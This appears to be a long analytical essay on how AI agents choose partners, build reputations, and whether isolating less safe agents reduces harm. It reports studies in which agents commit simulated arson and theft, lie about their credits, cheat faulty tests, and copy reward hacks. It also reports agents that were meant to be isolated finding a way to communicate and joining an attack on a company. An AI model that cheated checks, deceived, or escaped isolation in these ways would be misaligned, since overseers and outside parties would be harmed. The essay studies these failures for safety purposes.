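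Cooperation is hard to sustain when agents hold different opinions of the same partner, because one agent's fair punishment then looks to another like an unprovoked betrayal. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained simpler agents by trial and error and varied how widely they shared their opinions. The extent of sharing affected cooperation in both games they studied. In one, where agents harvest apples that stop growing back if overpicked, sharing opinions also led to more sustainable and peaceful behaviour.

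Tewolde and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where cheating pays. On a scale from 0% if everyone cheats to 100% if everyone cooperates, the agents' average payoff was 7% when nothing was added to encourage cooperation. It rose to only 32% when agents met a new random partner each round and saw that partner's recent conduct. It fell to 23% when they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, although in theory this information helps agents distinguish a cheat from an agent that was punishing one.

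One possible reason is that these agents could punish a cheat only by defecting, which went on their own record. An agent that can refuse a link avoids this problem. Lasting links may also be easier to manage than a series of strangers with records, since payoffs reached 59% when agents stayed with the same partner. Payoffs were highest, at 80%, under contracts that moved payments between partners.

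Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. When nothing supported cooperation, payoffs fell to 2% as the more cooperative models lost users. When agents kept the same partners, payoffs rose to 99%. Competition between models can therefore make honesty more common or eliminate it, depending on whether models that cheat keep getting cooperative partners. The simulation didn't cover reputation, because the researchers couldn't find a sensible way to model it for agents that change partners every round.

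### Which preferences partner choice rewards

Wang and Wu (2025) built a mathematical model of this kind of competition in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. Agents in the model have different preferences, which determine whom they work with and how they behave. The kinds of agent that earn more become more common. The model describes human evolution, but developers who copy their most profitable agents could create similar selection pressure.

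The agents that do well care about the pair's total payoff, which Wang and Wu call efficiency, and prefer partners who share their preferences, which is homophily. Agents with other preferences can't earn more than these agents, and they do worse if their preferences lead them to waste some of the possible payoff when paired with their own kind.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why efficiency helps. An agent that cares about the pair's total always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if its partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if its partner defects. It also prefers a partner like itself, because the pair then earns 6 units instead of the 5 it would earn with a defector. Such agents pair up and earn 3 units each, while selfish agents are left with each other and earn 1 each.

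Homophily matters when the best joint result is unequal. Suppose a pair does best when one partner gets 8 units and the other gets 2. An agent that cares only about the total will accept either role, so an outsider who insists on the 8 can exploit it repeatedly. If these agents work only with each other, they average 5 each.

When agents can't see each other's preferences, mild homophily may not be enough. An agent with a bad partner may hesitate to leave because the next one could be worse. Wang and Wu show that a stronger form, which they call parochialism, still succeeds. A parochial agent puts no value on working with anyone unlike itself, so it loses nothing by leaving such a partner.

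This is the best theoretical case for sorting by trustworthiness, but it doesn't show that the result is good for everyone. Parochial agents would turn down honest outsiders, including those who could be useful bridges between clusters. An agent that cares about the pair's total may also care about nobody outside the pair, and the price-fixing agents from the earlier example would fit this description. Wang and Wu also assume that agents can look for new partners without spending time or resources, so their theorem gives little indication of how long it takes honest agents to find each other.

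### When reputations are wrong

All this assumes that dishonest agents get bad reputations and honest agents get good ones. On the ERC-8004 registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, 98.7% to 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On the Base blockchain, only 6% of reviewers had made the kind of payment agents use there.

The scores are also easy to manipulate. A simple average lets one extreme rating outweigh all the others, and the registries set almost no limit on how high or low a rating can be. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the score of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero. Even with ratings capped at 100, one more perfect rating would lift the typical agent's score above 90. If the median were used instead of the average, an attacker would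 need to control about half the ratings.

Honest ratings can also mislead. Some reviewers on Ethereum rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same heading, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. The poor results with bare 0s and 1s in Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggest that language models would struggle with such numbers too.

A cheat can also discard a bad reputation by taking a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this among the standard attacks, along with earning a good reputation in order to exploit it later. If new names are easy to get, agents have to distrust every newcomer until it has proved itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a newcomer earns only 1 unit in its first round. A cheat that then betrays its partner for 5 units and changes its name averages (1 + 5)/2 = 3 units a round, as much as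 an established honest agent. If newcomers earn 1 unit in each of their first two rounds, the cheat averages only 2.33, so it would do better by staying honest. But every honest newcomer then loses 4 units over those two rounds, because other agents can't tell it from a cheat with a new name.

Tewolde and colleagues' agents did the reverse, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Partners lacked a history only in the first round, so the models may just have started out friendly. But in a market where agents treated newcomers this way, cheats would benefit from changing their names.

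Established agents face the opposite danger, because a single bad report can exclude them permanently. Ren and colleagues cite research in which language models often never cooperated again after one betrayal. If honest agents received a false bad report on 1% of jobs, and one report meant permanent exclusion, only 37% of them would still have partners after 100 jobs.

Temporary exclusion does less damage and can still deter cheating. Suppose that cheating leads to a bad report with probability d, honest work leads to one with probability e, and each report costs an agent L rounds at 1 unit. Otherwise, an honest agent earns 3 a round and a cheat earns 5. Over a long period, honesty then earns more when

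L > 1/(d − 2e).

If others report 80% of cheating and wrongly report 5% of honest work, two rounds of exclusion are enough to make honesty a better strategy than cheating. If they report 50% of cheating and wrongly report 20% of honest work, it takes more than ten rounds. If honest agents get bad reports at least half as often as cheats do, no length of exclusion is enough. False reports therefore weaken every agent's reason to be honest, as well as hurting the agents they target.

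Better evidence would help more than harsher punishment. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from payments instead of reviews. It starts from the sellers a buyer already trusts and follows payments to others, so fake accounts count for little unless payments connect them to those sellers. The researchers, who work at the payments company Circle, tested this on 66 million transactions by AI agents. In their simulations, an attacker had to spend 20% as much as all the buyers combined to manipulate the ratings, which were about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method.

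But a payment doesn't show that the seller did honest work. And if an honest newcomer has no customers in the buyer's network, the buyer would have no payments to trace, so ratings that are harder to fake may also make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

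## Does sorting isolate less safe agents, and does that help?

When honest agents drop dishonest partners, as they did in Ren and colleagues' experiment with reputations, they separate less safe agents from safer ones and leave the less safe agents to work only with each other. This helps if bad conduct spreads from partner to partner, but does damage if less safe agents behave worse together. Experiments from 2026 found both effects. Working with safer partners restrained some agents a great deal and others hardly at all, so isolation probably makes sense for only some less safe agents.

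### Two arguments about bad company

The argument for isolation has four premises:

1. Bad conduct and false beliefs spread along links.
2. Safer agents can pick them up.
3. Cutting the links between safer and less safe agents stops this.
4. Less safe agents do no more harm together than they would in mixed company.

The argument for mixing has four premises of its own:

1. An agent's conduct depends partly on its partners.
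2. Safer partners restrain less safe agents.
3. Less safe agents that lose their safer partners keep working, but with each other.
4. Safer agents get worse by less than the less safe agents improve.

Both arguments depend on partners influencing each other, so evidence of influence doesn't settle which is right. They differ on which type of agent has more influence on the other, and on what happens to agents after they are excluded. If an excluded agent stopped operating, it couldn't be made worse by bad company.

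We can write the comparison as a condition. Mixing lowers total harm when

N(U) × S(U) × (fall in the less safe agents' rate) > N(S) × S(S) × (rise in the safer agents' rate).

Here U stands for the less safe agents and S inside brackets for the safer ones. S before a bracket is the average severity of one violation, N is the number of agents, and the rate is the share of an agent's actions that break the rules. The condition assumes that all agents take the same number of actions.

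### Four models in one town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates in simulated towns of ten agents, each run for 15 days. The agents had roles such as risk researcher and conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for talking, trading, voting and moving. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Their prompt mentioned punching others as a way to gain influence, while warning that violence was a crime.

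In four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The towns were otherwise the same at the start.

| Model | Survivors among ten agents in own town | Rule-breaking in own town | Rule-breaking in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
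| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived, but survival is a poor measure of good conduct. According to *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the study, the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and died within a week because they neglected their own survival.

The Grok agents are the best evidence for mixing, because their violation rate fell by 4.2 percentage points when they were mixed with other agents. If there were as many safer agents as Grok agents, and all violations were equally serious, mixing would reduce harm as long as the safer agents' rate rose by less than 4.2 points. With nine safer agents for each Grok agent, the limit would be 4.2/9, or about 0.47 points. The Claude agents' rate rose by only 0.04 points, well below both limits. But if a violation by a safer agent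 did ten times as much damage, perhaps because people had trusted it with more, the limit at nine to one would drop to 0.047 points, and mixing would barely reduce total harm.

Across the whole mixed town, agents committed 237 violations. We estimate that they would have committed about 385 if they had taken the same number of actions but broken rules as often as in their own towns. Mixing was therefore associated with almost 40% fewer violations, and the Grok agents accounted for nearly two thirds of that difference. However, three agents survived in the mixed town, while five would have survived if each model's agents had done so at the same rate as in their own towns.

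Grok agents may have broken rules less often in the mixed town partly because they had different roles there, and not only because they lived with safer agents. In their own town, Grok agents filled all ten roles, including the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended "physical confrontations". In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that job, and the Grok agents were a scientist, an architect of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude. But to isolate the effect of living with other models, they would need to compare Grok agents in the same roles in both towns.

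Retaliation plausibly explains why an agent's companions mattered. Violence in the Grok town began when one agent punched another, which immediately punched back. Within 90 minutes, agents had moved on to threats and theft. A partner that doesn't hit back would end such a chain of retaliation early.

The Gemini agents hardly changed, and by number of crimes they may not have improved at all. They committed about 68 each in their own town and 73 each in the mixed one, though this comparison is rough because Emergence AI counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper attributes only 237 to individual agents. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of those 237, and the third committed three. Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The paper suggests this could reflect growing restraint, but the company's account has a simpler explanation, that seven of the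 ten agents had died.

The Claude agents' three violations look more like retaliation than imitation, although Emergence AI describes Claude agents as picking up coercive tactics from their peers. All three came from one agent, Kade, which took more than 4,000 actions. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice before Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Either separating the two agents or stopping Flora's arson would have prevented this.

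Claude agents looked safest on violence and theft, but the Claude town had the most confirmed cases of an agent begging for credits while it still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such cases there by checking agents' statements against records of who held how many credits. These came from only a few episodes, because an agent that told the same lie to five others counted five times. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents.

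All these figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that other runs followed the same broad pattern, but the numbers varied. The models were cheaper versions, and newer ones have since replaced them. Most importantly for sorting, the researchers decided who lived with whom. If agents had been free to choose, they might have avoided the Gemini agents that committed arson.

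### Which agents change in better company?

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, assigned peers at random, which makes cause and effect much clearer. They gave 1,260 agents coding tasks that the agents could pass only by cheating, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. In one task, the test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year, and an agent could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that one year.

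Each team had three agents that ran on the same model and shared a chat with a fourth member, which the researchers controlled. In some teams, the fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

With a silent peer, 62.9% of agents cheated. This rose to 66.2% with a cheating peer and fell to 55.7% with an honest one. Out of 420 agents in each condition, about 14 more agents cheated with the cheating peer and about 30 fewer with the honest peer, so the honest peer's effect was about twice as large.

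Those averages combine very different models. Peers changed the behavior only of models that cheated some of the time on their own, not of those that nearly always or almost never did. This weakens both of the arguments above. Isolating a model that nearly always cheats doesn't make it cheat more, since honest partners wouldn't have changed its behavior. A model that almost never cheats doesn't need to be kept away from cheaters to stay honest, though separation may still protect it from being cheated. The models that cheat some of the time would benefit most from honest partners.

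Sorting could therefore do the most damage when honest agents refuse to work with undecided agents as well as committed cheats. A reputation score may not distinguish between them. Two agents that each cheated on half of their recent jobs would have the same score, even if one was copying its partners and the other would have cheated regardless of what its partners did.

Bad conduct can also spread without anyone recommending it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined reward hacking, which it defines as getting a good score by cheating on the test, in groups of agents that could see each other's graded work. Agents copied cheats that an automated check had approved, although their instructions forbade cheating. Most even copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. The study tested only one Anthropic model, but it suggests that a shared record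 of past work can spread cheating just as a link between agents can, so agents that refuse to work with a cheating agent could still learn to cheat from its code.

### One bad partner or two

The effect of mixing also depends on how many less safe agents end up in the same group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a game in which each agent received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or contribute them to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the five, so each contributed token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.32 to the agent that gave it.

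Groups of five Qwen agents never contributed anything when they couldn't talk, and contributed something 62% of the time when they could. In a group with four Claude agents, one Qwen agent and no manager to punish anyone, cooperation stayed at 99.5% for all 20 rounds. Being grouped with Claude agents seems to have made the Qwen agent more cooperative, though some of the increase from zero came from being able to talk.

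Two defectors were harder to contain. In every group with both a Qwen and a Grok agent and no manager, those two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. When the groups could elect a manager with the power to punish and reward, cooperation reached 99% to 100% in every mix. Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation, so these percentages can stay high even if agents give less.

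If one defector in a group of five is manageable but two are not, random mixing isn't a good alternative to sorting. Suppose 20% of a large population are defectors. If the agents sort completely, 20% of the groups consist entirely of defectors. If they form groups at random, about 26% of the groups contain at least two defectors, although most of those groups still have a majority of cooperators.

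Placing exactly one defector in each group would keep every group within the limit. But agents that choose their own collaborators probably wouldn't sort this way, since each group would rather have another reliable contributor. They would need a reason to accept a defector, such as a payment or an instruction from their owner.

### Sorting and epidemics

An agent that rarely starts bad conduct may still continue it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 20 simulated work settings. On normal tasks, agents from four systems did something harmful 0% to 5% of the time. When the researchers inserted harmful work in progress and told the agents to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. The agents were also more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harm. An agent that looks safe when tested alone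 may therefore be much less safe once it takes over work from others.

The researchers placed the harmful work in the agent's own history, which probably influences the agent more than a message from a partner would. They also didn't show that harm would then spread from agent to agent on its own. But their comparison of bad conduct to an infection is useful for thinking about sorting.

Suppose an agent that has picked up bad conduct passes its work to four others. A less safe agent has a 40% chance of continuing the conduct, and a safer one has a 5% chance. If agents work only with their own type, each affected agent in the less safe cluster passes the conduct to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 others on average, so it spreads. If every agent instead works with two agents of each type, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, and the conduct dies out because the safer agents block it, much as vaccinated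 people block a disease.

Mixing does more harm than segregation if the conduct spreads more easily. If less safe agents continue it 80% of the time, each affected agent in the mixed network affects an average of 1.7 others. The outbreak then grows in the mixed network too, where it also reaches safer agents that segregation would have protected. So mixing works better than segregation against conduct that spreads moderately well, but worse against conduct that spreads very easily.

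Developers can also try to make agents less susceptible. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents became more antisocial as they played repeated games that tested cooperation. Repeating the agents' instructions often made the problem worse, but reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it. If that method lowered the 80% chance in the example to 40%, mixing would stop the outbreak instead of spreading it.

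### Why false beliefs spread in tight groups

A belief can spread differently from an infection, because an agent may want to hear it from several others before accepting it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked agents whether they would accept a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and varied how many of their ten peers had already accepted it. For a plausible forecast, an agent typically needed three peers to have accepted it if they were experts, but more than nine if they were unreliable. The agents' instructions mattered even more, since those told to be credulous accepted a forecast after a single peer had, while those told to be sceptical never did.

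The researchers then placed 30 agents in clustered and random networks with the same average number of partners per agent. An agent's partners were often partners of each other in the clustered networks, but usually not in the random ones. When a forecast was moderately hard to believe, 67% of agents in the clustered networks ended up believing it, compared with 43% in the random ones.

Overlapping partners explain the difference. If two believers share many partners, those partners hear the claim twice. If the believers' partners are scattered across the network, most hear it only once and remain unconvinced. Agents in a small, isolated group are likely to share many partners, so a false belief could become established there more easily than in an open network.

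The claim would also have trouble spreading outside the group. An outsider with only one partner in the group would hear it from only one agent, which usually isn't enough to convince them. This helps protect safer agents that have a single link to a less safe cluster, unless they are credulous. But corrections also have trouble getting in, because one outsider may not be enough to convince an agent surrounded by believers. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general trade-off, in which dense links spread errors quickly and sparse links make it harder for a group to correct them.

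Cutting off the source of a false belief may also do nothing for agents that have already adopted it, so isolation may have to come early. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that would never give up the belief, then gradually removed their pressure on the others once everyone had been convinced. The others kept believing. The experiments covered only two harmless topics and used small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Stronger models may be harder to convince and easier to correct.

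### Keeping less safe agents at the edge

Safer agents can keep less safe agents in less influential positions, rather than cutting them off or treating them like everyone else. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how much position matters with a simple game. Two linked agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and over time a population usually settles on one word.

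Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using the choices of four older models, including GPT-4o. All the agents began with the same word, except for a committed group that always used the other one. The researchers looked for the smallest share of committed agents that would convert the whole population at least half the time. In a network with a few very well-connected hubs, this minimum was typically 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they held random ones and 35% if they held the least connected.

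It would therefore take about thirteen times as many stubborn agents at the edge as at the hubs. By contrast, Seyedin and colleagues' single Qwen agent behaved well with only four partners, so an agent might be restrained without many links. A less safe agent with a few safer partners might therefore be easier to control than one with many links or none.

Position mattered much less when links were spread more evenly, with typical shares of 6%, 13% and 15%. Such networks are closer to Bjerre-Nielsen's model, where every agent has room for the same number of partners. Position matters more in networks like those in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiments, where stronger models usually became central. A capable but dishonest agent could become central by doing good work, then use that position to spread bad habits.

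The game is very different from real misconduct. Agents had no reason to prefer either word except to match their partners, whereas cheating can benefit an agent even if no others cheat. The results also varied widely. Some populations abandoned their word even when no agents were committed to the alternative, while others kept it until at least 95% were.

### Avoiding an agent because of its partners

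If bad conduct can spread through an intermediary, safer agents may avoid anyone who works with less safe ones. *Group Segregation in Social Networks* (Aits, Carver and Turrini, 2019) shows how a group can reject one of its own members in this way. Its model extends Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, in which agents gain from their partners' partners, by letting agents also lose from them.

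For example, suppose there are five safer agents and five less safe ones, and keeping a link uses no resources. One of the safer agents is tolerant and works with all five less safe agents. Each of the other four gains 0.5 units from a safer partner and loses 0.125 for each less safe agent two steps away. By linking to the tolerant agent, each would gain 0.5 units but lose 5 × 0.125 = 0.625, so they refuse, although they would accept if the tolerant agent had no other contacts. They would also accept if there were only three less safe agents, because each would then lose only 0.375.

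The resulting network is pairwise stable, with the four intolerant agents still linked to each other and the tolerant agent left with only less safe partners. The intolerant agents' refusal to work with the tolerant one makes sense if harm really does spread through it from its partners to them. But if the tolerant agent was restraining its partners, the others are penalising it for work that also benefits them. Other safer agents would then have a reason to drop their less safe partners, including any undecided ones that could have improved by following an honest example.

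Agents can judge a potential partner by its other collaborators only if they know who those collaborators are. Current agent cards don't include that information. Some reputation systems could reveal it, since a record of payments or reviews also shows who has dealt with whom. A system built to expose cheats could therefore also discourage honest agents from working with any agent that has a mixed record.

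Aits and colleagues show that, when there are three or more types of agent, agents may tolerate a partner they dislike because it connects them to others they value. A less safe agent could therefore keep its safer partners if it connects them to an excellent specialist.

### Who remains exposed

A less safe agent that safer agents refuse to work with can still take on clients, send messages and buy things. If two such agents work together on a client's accounts, neither has an honest partner that might report a concealed mistake. The client may not know that safer agents have refused to work with these two.

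If Grok agents' conduct towards clients changed with their company as much as their conduct in the simulated towns did, they would commit 46 violations against clients per 1,000 actions in an isolated cluster, compared with 4 in mixed company. Isolating them would spare the safer agents' clients less than one violation per 1,000 actions. Counting only harm to other agents would leave out the harm to clients, and might make isolation look better than it is.

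Clients who discover the problem can at least leave, but people who never hired the agents can't, such as customers who pay more because two pricing agents collude. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and that many joined an attack on an outside company. Their isolation had depended on technical barriers, which are usually stronger than other agents' refusal to work with them.

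Isolation protects the public more if it also restricts what the isolated agents can do. The company running them can limit their internet access, spending and tools, or shut them down. Safer agents that decline to work with them can't do any of this, and may also lose the chance to notice what the cluster is doing.

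## Getting agents to link across types

A platform that wants strong and weak agents to work together can pay them to do so, assign them to mixed groups, or recommend partners from the other cluster. Under any of these remedies, agents can still drop or ignore a partner. Payments can sustain a better network, but in the six-agent ring the platform would have to keep paying for as long as the ring lasts. Assignment backfired in an experiment with students at a military academy. Recommendations raised cooperation in groups of people, but people may have responded for reasons that AI agents don't share.

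### What a bridge costs

Bjerre-Nielsen proposes that a policymaker pay agents for keeping links to named partners of the other type. He proves that, with two types, such payments can move agents from separate clusters to a network with two bridges.

In his six-agent example, with indirect connections worth 15% of direct ones, the ring raises total value by only 1.3 units, from 60 to 61.3. But the three weak agents gain 7.45 units, while the three strong ones lose 6.15. Among the strong agents, the two with bridges lose 7.5 between them and the third gains 1.35. Without continuing payment, the two with bridges will go back to their triangle.

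If the weak agents contribute nothing, the payer has to move 7.5 units to gain 1.3, so the ring isn't worth having if raising and paying out each unit uses up more than about 17% of it. The money also goes to agents that were already the best off. The weak agents with bridges gain 3.05 each, so they could cover most of the sum themselves. If they handed over all of that gain, the payer would need to add only 0.7 units per bridge.

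Paying for one bridge isn't enough. The first bridge leaves a strong agent with an empty slot, which cuts its payoff from 18 to 11.7. That agent would gain 6.3 by getting its old partner back, so it can outbid a payer who only just covers the partner's loss. Bjerre-Nielsen therefore notes that two agents of each type may need compensation.

Even two payments of 3.75 might not keep the ring stable if each depends only on the recipient's own bridge. Suppose A and B are the two strong agents that have bridges. A drops its bridge and links to B, and B makes room by dropping the third strong agent. A now has two strong partners and still reaches the weak agents through B, so it gets 19.35 instead of 14.25, while B gets the same as before. A's gain of 5.1 is more than the 3.75 payment it loses, so it can offer B a little to agree. Total value then falls to 56.2.

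To prevent this, the payer could give A and B 5.1 each, or 10.2 in total. Paying each of them slightly more than 3.75 only if both bridges exist would be cheaper. A's move would then cost the two of them their combined payment of just over 7.5 and gain them only 5.1.

Paying agents to hold bridges makes more sense in larger groups, because two bridges are still enough. In the earlier example with ten agents of each type, where indirect connections are worth 5% of direct ones, two bridges raise total value by 22.4 units. The two strong agents that hold them lose only 4.2 each, or 8.4 together.

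Another option is to raise the limit on how many partners an agent can have. If one strong and one weak agent in the six-agent example could each take a third partner, they could link without dropping anyone. The strong agent would get 21.9 instead of 18, the weak one 5.9 instead of 2, and the other four would gain 1.35 each. Total value would rise to 73.2, and no one would need to be paid. An extra partner uses computing power. But where a platform sets the limit itself, for example by capping requests, raising the cap for work across types could be cheaper than paying agents to give up partners they prefer.

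### Who could pay

Agents can also pay each other to form links, without money from an authority. Bloch and Jackson (2004), in *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players*, study agents that bargain over payments while they form links, as airlines do when they agree to sell seats on each other's flights. In the simplest version, each agent names an offer or a demand for each of its possible links, and a link forms if the offers cover the demands. This version often fails to produce the best network.

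Bloch and Jackson then let agents contribute to links between others, so everyone who benefits from a link can help pay for it. They also let agents make payments depend on the whole network, which deals with moves like A's that change several links at once. With both kinds of payment, an efficient network can be an equilibrium under mild conditions if links don't harm third parties. If they do, agents must also be able to pay others not to form links.

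With contributions from third parties, the agents could form the ring without leaving anyone worse off than in the triangles. The two agents without bridges gain 1.35 units each, so each could contribute 0.7 towards a bridge and keep 0.65. If each weak agent with a bridge also gives up its 3.05, each strong agent with a bridge gets the 3.75 it needs. But all six agents have to take part, and Bloch and Jackson show only that agents can sustain an efficient network, not that they will find it. If every agent demands more than the others will offer, no links form.

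On an agent marketplace, the operator is the most obvious party to compensate strong agents for building bridges, because its commission gives it a share of everyone's output, but that share may be too small. With a 10% commission, the operator would earn 2.24 units from the two bridges between groups of ten, while the strong agents would lose 8.4. It would profit only if the weak agents with bridges passed on most of their gains, leaving the operator only 1.6 units to cover. A company that owns all the agents can tell them to build the bridges.

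Payments for links would also attract cheats. A firm could register a weak agent, link it to its own strong one and collect money for a useless link. Xiong and colleagues found many fake accounts on agent registries, so an operator would do better to pay for finished work that a client has checked than for the link itself.

### Assigning agents to mixed groups

A platform could instead put strong and weak agents in the same group and let them decide how to work together. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) tried this with first-year students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy divides them into squadrons of about 30, who live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little contact with other squadrons.

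For years the academy had assigned students to squadrons at random, so the researchers could estimate how students influenced each other's grades. The weakest third of students did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a university entrance test. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of high scorers was associated with a gain of about 0.046 grade points. The average grade was about 2.8.

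The researchers used this estimate to design squadrons for the students who arrived in 2007 and 2008. Half the students were assigned to squadrons at random. A program assigned the other half to give weak students as many high-scoring squadron mates as possible. It put weak students and high scorers together in some squadrons and most of the average students in others. High scorers made up 38% of a weak student's squadron on average, compared with 28% in earlier years.

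| Students | Predicted effect on grades | Actual effect on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The design lowered the grades of the weakest students, whom it was meant to help, and raised those of the middle students. The average across all students hardly changed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the harm, because when Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times using their earlier estimates, the effect on the weakest students was negative in only 39 runs. In the randomly assigned squadrons of the same years, high scorers still seemed to help weak students.

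A later survey, which about a quarter of the students answered, suggests what went wrong. In the designed squadrons, weak students had a share of weak study partners 17.1 percentage points higher than in the random ones. If students had picked partners at random, the gap would still have been 12.5 points, because the design put more weak students together. The other 4.6 points came from the students' own choices.

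The separation was clearer in their friendships. If students had chosen friends at random, the share of high scorers among weak students' friends would have risen by 11.2 points, but it rose by only 0.4. The strongest students also avoided the weakest as friends and as study partners.

Self-sorting may therefore explain only part of the result. The design also surrounded weak students with other weak students and removed average students who may have been helping them. Carrell and colleagues say they can't rule out this explanation. The earlier data showed no sign of this problem, since weak students had done no worse in squadrons that happened to contain many weak and many strong students.

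### Why average members hold a group together

*Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2022) uses a model to explain how a small change in a group can help its weakest members while a larger one hurts them. Each student chooses friends and how hard to work. Friends benefit from each other's effort, but hard work makes a friendship more difficult to keep up. In the version closest to the academy, a student's effort settles at the average of their own ability and their friends' efforts. Students keep a friend only if that friend works at least half as hard as they do.

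Sadler and Golub compare three squadrons of five.

| Abilities | Friendships | Effort of the weakest two |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Everyone with everyone | 5.5 |
| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Everyone with everyone | 6 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | Two separate groups | 4 |

Replacing one average student with a strong one helps the weak students, but replacing a second average student splits the squadron into separate groups. Before anyone has friends, the strong students' effort is 9 and the weak students' is 4, a gap too wide for the strong students to want weak friends. An average student, with ability 6, is close enough to befriend both. If an average student has one weak and one strong friend, the weak friend's effort rises to about 5.1 and the strong friend's falls to about 7.6, which is close enough for those two to become friends.

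The third squadron would stay together if all five were already friends. The weak students would then work at 6.5 and the strong ones at about 7.3, and under the model's payoffs even the strong students would be better off than in their own group. These students are stuck in separate groups, like the agents in de Martí and Zenou's model, so a temporary intervention could have a lasting effect. Sadler and Golub suggest that a more coordinated effort to get the students working together might succeed where housing them together failed.

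Agents of middling capability would also help link the clusters in Bjerre-Nielsen's model. Suppose three agents of capability 2 join the three strong agents of capability 3 and the three weak ones of capability 1. By his formula, strong and middling agents will form a bridge once indirect connections are worth 2.7% of direct ones, middling and weak agents at 7.7%, and strong and weak agents at 18.2%. If indirect connections are worth 15%, the middling agents would therefore connect the other two clusters without any payment. A developer who wants a mixed team to stay mixed has reason to include some mid-range models as well as the best and the cheapest.

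Sadler and Golub's result depends on links being harder to keep when an agent works harder. If working harder instead made an agent want more partners, their model would produce hubs, with the best-connected agents linked to every partner of the less connected agents. An AI agent that can run extra copies of itself when it is busy may fit this second case better.

AI agents can ignore assigned partners at least as easily as students can. An orchestrator may never call a weak subagent on its list, and A2A agents can reject a task. To check whether different types of agents in a group actually work together, an operator should therefore measure how much work passes between the types rather than rely on the list of members.

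The operator can also make partners harder to ignore by giving each one something the others need. Zhang and Krishnamurthy did this by splitting the information for each question among the agents. But Lee's experiment with group labels showed that contact alone doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

### Recommending partners

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program, the planner, by trial and error on simulated players to recommend links between people. They then tested it with groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost 0.05 units per partner and gave each partner 0.1, or defect, which cost nothing. The planner used everyone's latest choice and all the existing links to suggest which links to add or cut, and players were free to refuse.

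About 70% of players cooperated at the start. The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives.

| Recommendations | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| None, with fixed links | 42.8% |
| Random | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

The planner almost always recommended links between cooperators. It also recommended cutting nearly every link between two defectors, but it didn't isolate defectors from cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector weren't linked, it recommended linking them 58% of the time, and when they were, it recommended cutting the link 50% of the time. It was more lenient with defectors early in the game and more protective of cooperators later. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few partners, nearly all of them cooperators. The single Qwen agent among four Claude agents in Seyedin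 and colleagues' study was in a similar position.

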